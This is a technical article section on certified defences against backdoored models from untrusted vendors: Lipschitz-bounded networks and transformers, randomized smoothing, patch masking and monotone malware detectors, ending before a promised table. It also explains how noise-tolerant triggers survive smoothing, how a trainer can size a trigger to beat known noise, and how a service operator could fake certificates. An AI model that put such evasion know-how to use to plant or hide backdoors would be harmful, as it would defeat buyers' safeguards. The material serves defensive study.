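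### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the leading results for BRONet (2025) and LipNeXt (2026), as percentages of test images. ImageNet is a much harder collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. "Synthetic data" means that the training set also included artificial images from a generative model.

| Dataset and network | Parameters | Synthetic data | Correct on unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
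|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 | |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 | |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 | |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 21.6 | |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | | |
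| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for radius 1 | 2 billion | no | 41.0 | | | 22.4 |

The largest CIFAR-10 network classifies 81.7% of the images correctly with a certificate at an l2 radius of 36/255. A certificate holds however the weights were produced, so the network's accuracy is at least 81.7% under any trigger of that l2 size or smaller. The network misclassifies 7.3% of the images even without a trigger, and it classifies the remaining 11.0% correctly but without a certificate at that radius.

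The constraint lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Ordinary classifiers passed 95% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on ImageNet about a decade ago. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt comes within a few points of that level, but only with half a billion parameters and synthetic data. On ImageNet it is at least 18 points behind, and training for a radius of 1 lowers its accuracy by another 16 points.

A larger network is not always certified against larger triggers. When LipNeXt grew from 64 to 256 million parameters without synthetic data, its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Its designers attribute this kind of decline to overfitting on a small dataset. AOL, an older network, certifies 49.0% at that radius without synthetic data but classifies only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly. More data helps, but slowly.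 Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

The ImageNet radii are also smaller than they look. At the common input size of 224×224 pixels, an image has 150,528 entries. Changing every entry by 8/255 looks just as faint as on a CIFAR-10 image, but the change has an l2 size of 12.2, which is seven times larger. A radius of 1 covers a change of only two thirds of a brightness step (1/255) in every entry. A change to a 3×3 patch has an l2 size of at most 5.20, as on CIFAR-10, but that limit is five times the largest radius in the table.

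### Transformers

Most language models and many image models are transformers, which rely on attention. The model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers. Attention replaces each list with a weighted average over the tokens in the input, using weights computed from dot products between tokens. The input therefore determines both the values being averaged and their weights. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that this standard form of attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when inputs can be arbitrarily large.

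To see why, suppose there are three tokens with the values 0, 10 and −10. The output for the first token is a weighted average of all three, with each token's weight proportional to the exponential of its product with the first. All the products are 0, so the weights are equal and the average is 0. If the first token moves to 0.01, the weights become proportional to 1.0001, 1.105 and 0.905, and the average rises to about 0.67, so the output moves 67 times as far as the input. With 100 and −100 in place of 10 and −10, the ratio for a very small move is about 6,700, and it keeps growing with the variance of the other tokens.

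The difficulty in bounding attention's Lipschitz constant comes from multiplying one part of the input by another, not from softmax, the function that turns dot products into weights. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in every lp norm, and reports measured values of up to 0.4999 on attention scores from the language model GPT-2.

A deployed model has a finite vocabulary, so its inputs are bounded and its attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* reviews bounds on this constant, but they grow with sequence length and input size, so they are weakest for long prompts.

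Newhouse and colleagues changed the transformer architecture so that they could enforce a Lipschitz bound throughout training. They divided attention's dot products by the number of entries in each vector instead of the square root of that number, which makes attention less sensitive to changes in its input. They removed layer normalisation, a rescaling step that can amplify small differences. An ordinary transformer adds each layer's output to its input, which can double the bound at every layer, so they took a weighted average of the two instead. After every training step, they limited the spectral norms of the weight matrices again.

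The table shows how often their models predicted the next token correctly.

| Training text and model size | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare, 2 million parameters | below 2 | 60% |
| Web text, 145 million parameters | 10 | 21.2% |
| Web text, 145 million parameters | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Web text, 145 million parameters | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Web text, unconstrained comparison model | none | 39.4% |

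The Shakespeare result shows that a tight bound is possible on a very small task. On web text, a bound of 10 reduces accuracy by almost half. The model that matches the unconstrained one needed four times as much training text, and its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless for certification, since it would turn a margin of 10 into a radius of less than 10⁻²⁶³. The true constant may be much lower. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number inside this model was 160, against 148,480 in the unconstrained one, so the model probably operates far from the worst case. But low values on ordinary text are weak evidence of how the model behaves when someone supplies a trigger.

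Even the bound of 10 gives little protection against a trigger phrase. Newhouse and colleagues measure an input change by the root mean square change in the token vector that moves most, and they limit each token vector to a root mean square of 1. Replacing one word can therefore change the input by up to 2, and so can rewriting the whole prompt. In either case, the bound allows the output to move by up to 20. A bound tight enough to stop a one-word trigger would also stop the model from responding to a completely different prompt.

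*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) treats the token being processed separately from its context, the tokens it attends to. The architecture has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the current token for any fixed context. Its constant with respect to the context is finite and depends on the number of layers and the range of the inputs. A trigger phrase elsewhere in the prompt acts through the context, so the constant of 1 does not limit its effect.

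This measure of distance between contexts averages over tokens, so if one token in a context of 1,000 moves by 5, the context moves by at most 0.005. A small Lipschitz constant in this measure would sharply limit how much a short trigger in a long prompt could change the output, but it would equally limit the effect of the word "not".

*LipSSM* (2026) avoids attention by using a state-space model, which processes a sequence through a running internal state. The model's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design. A numerical search for the inputs and weights that make it most sensitive found no value above 1. Such a search cannot prove the bound, but it could have revealed a serious mistake. For text classifiers, Brau and colleagues describe certificates that count edits to the input, which suits a short inserted phrase better than l2 distance does. As of October 2026, they know of no transformer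 with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### A bounded network can still contain a switch

A network with a Lipschitz bound can still switch its behaviour, but only gradually. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) restates a theorem that GroupSort networks with limited weights can come arbitrarily close to any Lipschitz function on a bounded region. These functions include ones with a secret rule, as long as the rule takes effect gradually enough as the input changes.

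Suppose a bank's loan score can change by at most 0.25 for each £1,000 change in the amount requested, and the bank approves scores above 0.5. A customer scores 0.1 when asking for £10,000. A secret rule could let the score climb to 0.6 at £12,000 and fall back to 0.1 at £14,000. The customer would be approved at £12,000, but also at every amount between £11,600 and £12,400, so a bank that tests amounts at £500 intervals will find the rule. If the limit is 0.05 per £1,000, the requested amount must rise by £10,000 for the score to reach 0.6, and the rule would approve this customer for any amount within £2,000 of the peak.

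By the same reasoning, if a triggered image gets a wrong answer with margin m, every image within m/(√2·L) of it gets the same wrong answer. The bound therefore rules out an exact-match trigger, one that fails after a slight alteration, unless its margin is very small. A defender can treat answers with small margins as unprotected. Noise-tolerant triggers, which still work after small alterations, remain possible and may still be hard to find. A ball of radius 0.354 is so small in the space of images with 3,072 entries that ordinary test photographs will almost never fall inside it.

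### What the buyer needs from the vendor

To check a vendor's claim that a network has Lipschitz constant 1, or a vendor's list of certified radii, the buyer needs the full architecture, all the weights and the code that prepares the inputs. That code is part of the function being certified. If it divides every pixel value by 0.25, for example, it multiplies the constant by 4 and cuts every radius to a quarter.

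The buyer then computes an upper bound on each layer's constant, multiplies the bounds, and divides the margins by √2 times the product. Power iteration is risky here because it approaches the spectral norm from below. If its estimate is 1% too low in each of 32 layers, the final radius is 38% too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the norm from above, such as Gram iteration.

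The buyer should do this even for layers that are orthogonal in theory. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* notes that one earlier design cuts off an infinite series, so its Lipschitz constant may exceed 1, and that another lost its orthogonality when training started from different weights.

The buyer can do these calculations without the training data, the training logs or the random numbers. But the buyer has to ask for a bounded Lipschitz constant before training, because the product bound of an ordinary network is usually too large to give a useful radius. If the vendor offers the model only as an online service, the buyer cannot do the calculations, and even someone who has inspected the weights cannot tell whether the service is running the same ones.

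## Adding noise when running a model one does not trust

To certify a Lipschitz network, a buyer needs its weights and a vendor who trained it for the purpose. A buyer who has neither can still limit a model's sensitivity from the outside. Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise works as follows:

1. Choose a noise scale s.
2. Make many copies of the input. To every entry of every copy, add an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s.
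3. Run the base model on each copy.
4. Average the answers if they are scores, or take the most common answer if they are classes.

Suppose the loan company's model gives each customer a score from −1 (refuse) to 1 (approve), and the bank adds noise with a standard deviation of £500 to the requested amount. The company's secret rule can make the base model's score jump from −1 to 1 when a customer adds 37 pence, but the smoothed score changes by at most 0.0006. This limit holds even if the bank does not suspect that there is a secret rule.

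### Why any base model becomes smooth

Write f for the base model, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and F(x) for the average of f(x + ε) over the noise ε. F(x) is a weighted average of the values of f, with weights that follow a bell curve centred on x. Moving x shifts the bell curve and leaves f unchanged. The slope of F in a direction u of length 1 therefore depends on the slope of the bell curve and not on the slope of f:

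slope = E[f(x + ε) · (u·ε)] / s².

Here E is the average over the noise, and u·ε is the component of the noise along u. This component is a normal variable with standard deviation s, and its average absolute value is s·√(2/π). Since f never exceeds 1 in absolute value,

|slope| ≤ E|u·ε| / s² = √(2/π) / s ≈ 0.80/s.

So F has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.80/s in l2, however abruptly f changes. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) derives this for s = 1, and *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) does so for any s. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) shows that the constant is half as large if the outputs lie between 0 and 1.

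In the loan example, s is £500, so the constant is 1.6 per £1,000, and a change of 37p moves the score by at most 0.0006. The general bound is the tightest possible without knowing more about f, because a model that jumps from −1 to 1 across a flat boundary reaches it.

### From votes to a certified radius

In classification, the smoothed model returns the class that the base model gives to the most noisy copies. Let p_A be the share of copies that the base model puts in this top class, and p_B the share for the runner-up. The slope bound for outputs between 0 and 1 applies to each share, so an input change of size r narrows the gap between them by at most 0.80·r/s. The answer therefore stays the same for any input change smaller than 1.25·s·(p_A − p_B).

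This is too cautious when the vote is lopsided, because the share changes at the maximum rate only when it is near one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the answer is safe up to

R = (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With s = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values are 2.33 and −2.33, so R = 0.58. The slope bound alone would give 0.31.

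For two classes, the proof relies on the most fragile base model consistent with p_A. That model has a flat boundary between the classes, perpendicular to the input change, and every noisy copy assigned to the losing class lies beyond it. The boundary must be s·Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the input for a share p_A of the noisy copies to fall on the near side. The vote changes only when the input itself crosses the boundary, so no change smaller than that distance can alter the answer.

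Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. They set p_B to 1 minus this bound, and abstain if the bound is not above one half.

The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is 0.99993, so the radius is at most 3.8·s. The limit falls to 2.5·s with 1,000 copies and 1.5·s with 100. The table shows how much noise a certificate would need to cover the common image triggers.

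| Trigger on a 32×32 colour image | l2 size | s needed if all 100,000 copies agree | s needed if p_A is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four entries changed by 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 8/255 in every entry | 1.74 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Half-pixel warp, typical difference 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 1.20 |
| Wave of magnitude 20/255 | 3.07 | 0.81 | 1.32 |
| 3×3 patch, at most | 5.20 | 1.36 | 2.24 |
| Overlay at 10% opacity, at most | 5.54 | 1.45 | 2.38 |

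The noise needed for a patch is larger than the difference between black and white. Only the four-entry trigger is clearly within reach.

### What the theorem for untrusted models assumes

Goldwasser and colleagues propose smoothing as a defence against a dishonest trainer. The robustness part of their Theorem 7.1 states that, for any two inputs x and y,

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ (e√2 / s) · ‖x − y‖.

The constant e√2 is about 3.84, nearly five times the 0.80 derived above. The printed proof drops a cross term when it compares two squared distances, but the result still follows from the sharper bound. This part of the theorem assumes nothing about the delivered model except that its outputs lie between −1 and 1.

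The accuracy part does need assumptions, and they concern the task. The ground truth, the function that the model ought to have learned, must have a Lipschitz constant L in l2, and the inputs must be spread evenly over a region of finite volume. The average error of the smoothed model is then at most the error of the base model plus

2 · L · s · √d,

where d is the number of input entries. The factor √d comes from the length of the noise. Each entry adds s² on average to the squared length, so a noise vector is typically about s·√d long. A 32×32 colour image has d = 3,072, so √d is 55.4. With s = 0.25, the noise vector is about 13.9 long, and the extra error can reach

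2 × L × 0.25 × 55.4 = 27.7·L.

Since all values lie between −1 and 1, no error can exceed 2, and the bound is uninformative unless L is below 0.072. L is much larger on real images. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes that Risse and colleagues found is 3.61 apart. A ground truth that gives one of them −1 and the other 1 has an L of at least 0.55, so the bound on the extra error is at least about 15.

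Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a much smoother ground truth, whose L is at most 1/d^(3/4), or 0.0024 for d = 3,072. Two images with values between 0 and 1 are at most 55.4 apart, so such a ground truth could differ by at most 0.13 between them, which is too little to separate classes.

The buyer therefore has to measure the accuracy of the smoothed model on labelled test data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this is safe to try, because the robustness bound holds whatever the test shows. The real loss is usually far smaller than the worst case, since random noise rarely points in the direction that would change an image's class. Cohen and colleagues measured these percentages on ImageNet:

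| Noise scale s | Correct on unaltered images | l2 radius | Certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 0.5 | 49 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 1.0 | 37 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 2.0 | 19 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 3.0 | 12 |

These results date from 2019, and *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* soon improved on them by training on attacked images. Even so, the 37% at a radius of 1 is well above the 22.4% that LipNeXt certified in 2026 with two billion parameters. The comparison is not quite fair to LipNeXt, because its certificates need only one run of the network and involve no sampling error. Cohen and colleagues also measured the 37% on only 500 of the ImageNet test images.

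A buyer should not expect the same accuracy from an ordinary model. Cohen and colleagues trained their base models on noisy images, and explain that a model trained only on clean images will not necessarily classify noisy ones correctly. The vendor would have to train with noise of scale s, and would then know how much noise the buyer plans to add. Alternatively, the buyer could put its own noise-removing program in front of the delivered model. The certificate would still hold, because the proof allows any base model, including this combination, but the buyer would again have to measure the accuracy.

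### Exact-match triggers vanish, noise-tolerant ones survive

A certificate covers every trigger up to a certain size. Noise also disables some much larger triggers, depending on how precisely the pattern must match to affect the base model.

Let T be the trigger region, the set of inputs on which a backdoored model and its clean counterpart give different answers. If we run both models on the same noisy copies, they can differ only on the copies that land in T. Since their outputs lie between −1 and 1, each of these copies contributes a difference of at most 2. Therefore

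|F_backdoored(x) − F_clean(x)| ≤ 2 · P(x + ε lands in T).

In a vote, the share of any class changes by at most P(x + ε lands in T).

Suppose all twenty binary digits in the loan company's secret pattern are the least significant digits of their fields. If the bank adds noise much larger than those digits to each field, the digits become effectively random in every noisy copy. Each copy then matches the pattern only by chance, about one time in a million, even if the customer submitted the pattern exactly. The trigger can therefore move the smoothed score by at most about 0.000002.

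The same happens with images when a trigger works only if four entries each stay within half a brightness step of fixed values. With s = 0.25, a correctly set entry stays within that window about 0.6% of the time, and all four do so about 1.5 times in a billion. An exact-match patch of l2 size 5.20 fails for the same reason, even though no certified l2 radius at this noise scale can exceed 0.95.

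A noise-tolerant trigger has a much larger region T. For example, the yellow 3×3 patch on a mid-grey background has an l2 size of 2.60. Suppose T contains every image that lies more than halfway from the clean image to the triggered one, measured along the line between them. The triggered image is then 1.30 from the edge of T. The noise along that line has a standard deviation of only 0.25, so about one noisy copy in ten million falls outside T, and the backdoor works almost as reliably as without noise.

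Adding more noise does not change the result of this vote. At s = 1, about 90% of the copies still fall in T, and the share stays above one half at any noise scale because the triggered image lies on the far side of a flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves the answers of any linear two-class classifier unchanged. A buyer who can only query the model usually cannot tell which kind of trigger it contains, so the certified radius is the only limit the buyer can rely on.

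Because of this weakness, Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a trainer who knows the noise scale can prepare a larger trigger. The trainer can also match the number of entries the trigger alters to the type of noise. In the extreme case, neutralising a backdoor may take so much noise that the model becomes useless on clean inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that smoothing "does not provide absolute immunity". There is little direct evidence on how smoothing performs against their own undetectable backdoors. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built one of these in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026) but did not test smoothing against it.

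### A certificate can protect the wrong answer

Suppose the bank's image checker runs the certification procedure on the picture with the yellow patch. All 100,000 noisy copies will very probably get the triggered answer, so the procedure returns a radius of 0.95, the largest possible at s = 0.25. The certificate is correct, because every image within 0.95 of the submitted one gets the answer the attacker wanted. It does not apply to the clean image, which is 2.60 away.

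The certificate shows only that if someone altered this input by less than R, the alteration did not change the answer. The buyer needs separate evidence that any alteration was smaller than R. The most common misreading is to take a large radius as a sign that the input is clean. A buyer who does this will place the most trust in inputs with the strongest noise-tolerant triggers, because those inputs have the largest radii.

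*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that a smoothed classifier can give an altered image the wrong label and certify it, even without a planted backdoor. The alterations were larger than the certified radius but smooth and close to neutral in colour, so the images still looked natural. In one case, the altered ImageNet picture had a certified radius of 0.24, against 0.13 for the original.

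On CIFAR-10 with s = 0.25, the mean radius was 0.35 for the altered images and 0.30 for the unaltered ones. With s = 0.50, the means were 0.65 and 0.47. Ghiasi and colleagues write that altered images get larger radii on average, but their ImageNet results are mixed. The two means are almost equal at s = 0.25, and at s = 1.00 the altered images have the smaller mean radius, 0.64 against 1.04. A buyer still could not screen inputs by radius, because many unaltered images also have small radii.

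Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a fallback of setting the noise so high that any larger alteration would be noticeable. These results also weaken that fallback, because an alteration can be large in l2 and still escape a human observer. A bank handling a loan application may have better grounds for ruling out large alterations, such as a signed copy of the original form.

*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out that an attacker can also use a published radius to narrow the search, since the certificate rules out all smaller changes. An attack that used certificates this way found the smallest successful alteration 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the alteration by more than 10%. This is a reason for a service that smooths its model not to show users the radius along with the answer.

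### What smoothing costs to run

Certification took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Newer hardware makes each run faster but doesn't reduce the number of runs. If an online service charges for each query, a certificate from 100,000 noisy copies costs as much as 100,000 ordinary answers.

Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies of each image, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and the smoothed model was right 65% of the time at s = 0.25. It abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to decide with the required confidence. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. These rates are for ordinary images. An attacker can make the model abstain much more often by altering an input by slightly less than its certified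 radius, which leaves the top class with barely more than half the votes. The buyer therefore needs a rule for abstentions, and approving the loan by default would let an attacker benefit from forcing one.

Estimating a smoothed score can take even more runs. Goldwasser and colleagues call the number of runs constant because it does not depend on the size of the input. Their formula gives about 1,500 runs for an estimate within 0.1 of the true average with 99.9% confidence, and about 152,000 for an estimate within 0.01. The bank's limit of 0.0006 applies to the exact average, so two estimates for the same customer may differ by more than that through sampling error alone.

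Sampling can also produce a few false certificates. At 99.9% confidence, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of claiming too large a radius, so a bank that issues 10,000 of them should allow for about ten errors. The calculation treats the answers to the noisy copies as independent, so the operator of an online service could deliberately cause false certificates by detecting a batch of copies and returning the same answer for all of them. The buyer should therefore draw the noise itself and, if possible, run the model on its own machines.

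### Faint changes to every entry

Gaussian noise suits the l2 norm. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote shares alone can certify an l2 ball of radius R and nothing outside it. This makes the guarantee weak in l-infinity. A change of size c in each of d entries has an l2 size of c·√d, so a radius R covers such a change only up to

c = R / √d.

On CIFAR-10, the radius of 0.58 from the earlier example covers a change of 0.0105 per entry, or 2.7 brightness steps. On a 224×224 colour image, the same radius covers only 0.4 of a step. Covering 8 steps per entry on the larger image would require R = 12.2, and therefore noise of at least s = 3.2, even if every copy gets the same label.

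Larger images can tolerate more noise, which offsets part of this loss. Averaging a 224×224 image over blocks of 4×4 pixels gives a 56×56 image and divides the standard deviation of the noise by 4. The larger image can therefore tolerate about four times as much noise before it becomes as hard to recognise as the smaller one, and its certified radius can be four times as large. But √d is also four times as large, so the limit per entry stays the same, and higher resolution does not improve the guarantee against faint changes even in this favourable case.

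### Masks instead of noise for patches

Noise is a poor defence against patches, because a patch can change a few pixels by the full range of brightness. A square patch that covers 2% of a 224×224 image is about 32 pixels wide and contains 3,072 entries, so its l2 size can reach 55.4. Certifying against it would take noise of about s = 14.5, so it is much easier to cover the patch up.

*PatchCleanser* (2021) does this with any image classifier, using two rounds of masks:

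1. Choose a set of masks such that, wherever a patch of the assumed size lies, at least one mask covers it completely.
2. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all these doubly masked images get the same answer as the first mask alone, return it.
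4. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

For the 32-pixel patch, 36 masks are enough. Each is 64 pixels wide, and they are placed at intervals of 32 pixels in a six-by-six grid. If the model gives the same prediction under every mask, the image needs 36 runs of the model, compared with 100,000 for a noise certificate.

The guarantee covers every clean image that the classifier labels correctly under all pairs of masks. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image, and let M be the mask that covers it. The classifier's answer under M is correct, so if every mask gives the same answer in the first round, that answer is correct. If the answers differ, any mask that gave a wrong answer fails the second round, because adding M covers the patch and restores the correct answer. If M's answer is in the minority, M passes the second round, because the patch stays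 covered whichever second mask is added. If M's answer is in the majority, the procedure returns it, because no wrong minority answer passes.

The proof holds however the classifier reacts to the patch, because the mask removes the patch before the image reaches the model. It therefore also covers a patch that activates a planted backdoor, even if the backdoor tolerates noise. But *PatchCleanser* reports experiments on adversarial patches, so a buyer should compute the certified share on the delivered model. With 36 masks, this takes 666 runs for each labelled test image, one for each mask and one for each pair of masks.

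*PatchCleanser* classified 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image, placed anywhere. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still quotes these original figures, but they probably understate what is possible now, since *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) keeps the two rounds of masks and changes the training to make the classifier more accurate on masked images.

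Masking depends on an assumption about the trigger's shape, just as noise depends on one about its l2 size. If the patch is larger than the buyer assumed, or if there are two patches far apart, there may be no mask that covers the whole trigger. Such masks also cannot hide an overlay or a warp, which changes almost every pixel. They would also fail to cover a trigger that alters one pixel in each corner of a CIFAR-10 image, but its l2 size of 0.60 is small enough for noise to work. With s = 0.25, a certificate covers this trigger on every image for which at least 99.2% of the noisy copies agree.

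## Restricting the direction of change with monotonicity

Noise and masks protect only against triggers up to an assumed size. Monotonicity does not require this assumption because it limits the direction in which a score can move. It is most useful where an attacker can easily change the input in one direction but not the other.

Malware detection is the best-studied case. Many detectors examine a program without running it and reduce it to a set of features, such as the permissions it requests and the library functions it imports. An attacker can easily add features by pasting in harmless code, but removing existing features is harder because the malware may need them to work.

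### Additions of any size

Let f(S) be the detector's "malicious" score for a program with the set of features S. The detector is monotone if

f(S ∪ T) ≥ f(S)

for every set T of added features. Suppose the detector flags programs that score 0.5 or more, and a piece of malware scores 0.8. However many features the attacker adds, the score stays at 0.8 or above.

A trigger made only of additions therefore cannot make the detector label a detected program as benign. According to *PBP* (2024), a paper on removing backdoors from malware classifiers, attackers who plant such backdoors generally want to get a chosen subset of malware past the detector. If a monotone detector flags a program, it will still flag that program after an attacker adds five particular strings as a trigger.

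The defender sees only the altered program but can still tell whether the added strings got it past the detector. If the altered program passes, its score is below 0.5, and the original cannot have scored higher, so the strings did not change the verdict. The verdict may still be wrong, since a detector that gives every program a score of 0 is also monotone.

### How to build a monotone model

The simplest way to make a neural network monotonic is to forbid negative weights. Increasing an input to a layer then cannot decrease any of the layer's weighted sums, and activation functions such as ReLU preserve this property because they never decrease as their input increases. The rule has to cover every layer. If a hidden unit computes ReLU(a − b) and the output layer gives it a weight of 1, adding feature b can lower the score even though the output weight is positive.

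In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested this on DeepDrebin, a neural network that detects Android malware. When only the last layer had non-negative weights, an attacker who knew the model could still hide all the malware it had detected. The attack never succeeded when every layer had non-negative weights.

Relaxing the monotonicity rule removes its guarantee. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, starts with strictly non-negative weights, then relaxes the restriction to gain accuracy. Another approach penalises falling scores at the training examples, but the trained model may still violate monotonicity elsewhere (*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*).

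Decision trees can also be monotone. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. When a tree splits on a feature, XGBoost sets a bound between the two branches and applies it to all later splits. If the bound is 0.4, for example, outputs on the "feature absent" branch cannot exceed 0.4, and outputs on the "feature present" branch cannot fall below it. This makes each tree monotone, so their sum is monotone too.

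MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues propose, needs the restriction only in its last layer. It works as follows:

1. A general text encoder turns each feature's name into a list of numbers, even if the name never appeared in training.
2. A small neural network, with no restriction on its weights, turns each list into 200 other numbers.
3. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps only the largest value among all the program's features. This step is max-pooling.
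4. A final layer with non-negative weights, the monotone head, adds up the 200 maxima to give the score.

Suppose there are two positions instead of 200. "Send text messages" becomes (0.9, 0.1) and "read contacts" becomes (0.4, 0.7), so the maxima are (0.9, 0.7). With final weights of 1 and 0.5, the score is 1.25. Adding a calendar function with the values (0.2, 0.3) changes neither maximum, and no other addition can lower them. The small network may have negative weights because it processes each feature separately, so adding a feature doesn't change the values of the others.

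### The features must be monotone too

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state what the guarantee requires. They write P ≤ P′ if the attacker can turn program P into program P′ with the transformations available to him. A feature mapping φ turns a program into a list of numbers, and the detector flags the program if f(φ(P)) is at least a threshold τ. The detector is robust if, whenever P ≤ P′,

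f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

Their Proposition 1 states that the detector is robust if φ and f are both monotone. If the attacker can turn P into P′, no entry of φ(P′) is smaller than the same entry of φ(P), because φ is monotone. Since f is also monotone, the score cannot fall.

The condition on φ often fails in practice. EMBER, a widely used set of features for Windows programs, includes the share of each byte value in a program's readable strings. An attacker can lower one byte's share by adding text made of other bytes, without removing anything. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight automated attacks on 200 detected malware samples for each model. With EMBER features, a monotone network resisted all eight attacks on 71.5% of the samples, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

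They also chose 40 features by hand that an attacker cannot easily lower. With these features, both the monotone network and the ordinary network resisted every attack, so the test doesn't show that monotonicity added anything. The monotone network was also much worse at detection. It ranked a random malicious program above a random benign one 69.0% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the ordinary network.

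Proposition 2 states a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone detector on suitably processed features. The printed proof assumes that a robust detector's score never falls, but the definition of robustness allows a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 if the threshold is 0.5. The result does hold for the detector's yes-or-no verdict, which can serve as the only processed feature because robustness means that the attacker cannot change it from "malicious" to "benign". Monotonicity therefore excludes no robust detector in principle, but the result does not help in finding good features.

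Sometimes a good processed feature is easy to find. An attacker who replaces one file-creation command with an equivalent one lowers the count of the first command but not the total count of both, so the total can serve as a monotone feature. Incer and colleagues similarly merged two ways of importing a library function into one feature.

Gimenez and colleagues' system, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. With EMBER features, it resisted the attacks on 96.0% of samples and ranked programs correctly 93.0% of the time. Its guarantee holds only if training includes every kind of change the attacker can make.

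The feature extractor also has to keep reporting all the original features after an attacker adds content. If it stops after 10,000 strings, the attacker can insert enough harmless strings to push the incriminating ones past the limit, and the monotone model never receives them.

### What monotonicity costs in detection

Incer and colleagues used 1.1 million Windows programs from 2011 to 2014. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. The monotone trees detected 61.9% of the malware on average and an ordinary classifier detected 74.6%, both with false alarms on about 1% of benign programs. Not all of the difference is due to monotonicity, because the monotone trees used only about half of the 200,000 features, after Incer and colleagues dropped those that an attacker could easily change in both directions.

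In *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) found that monotonicity reduced detection performance less on logs of what programs did while running. On complete logs, their monotone networks ranked a malicious program above a benign one at least 98.7% of the time, and an ordinary network almost always did. They then updated the score after every new line and kept the highest one, as a detector must to stop a program early. In a test on 1,000 logs, the ordinary network's figure fell to 51.1%, barely better than chance. The monotone networks' rankings did not change, because their highest score always comes at the end of the log.

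Herzog and colleagues ran the most recent large test, on 224,965 Android apps from Google Play. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it monthly with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured the results from July 2022 to December 2024. The attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps to each malicious one. Two of the five attacks chose the pieces at random, two chose them using the detector's outputs, and the last used full knowledge of the model.

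None of the five attacks hid malware that MalSets had detected. Against the detectors without a monotone guarantee, the attacks' average success rates ranged from 61% for one of the query-based attacks to 96% for the attack with full knowledge.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100. For the "under attack" column, the attacker with full knowledge altered the malware every month, and the altered apps also entered the monthly updates. The last column comes from a separate test in which the altered apps did not enter the updates.

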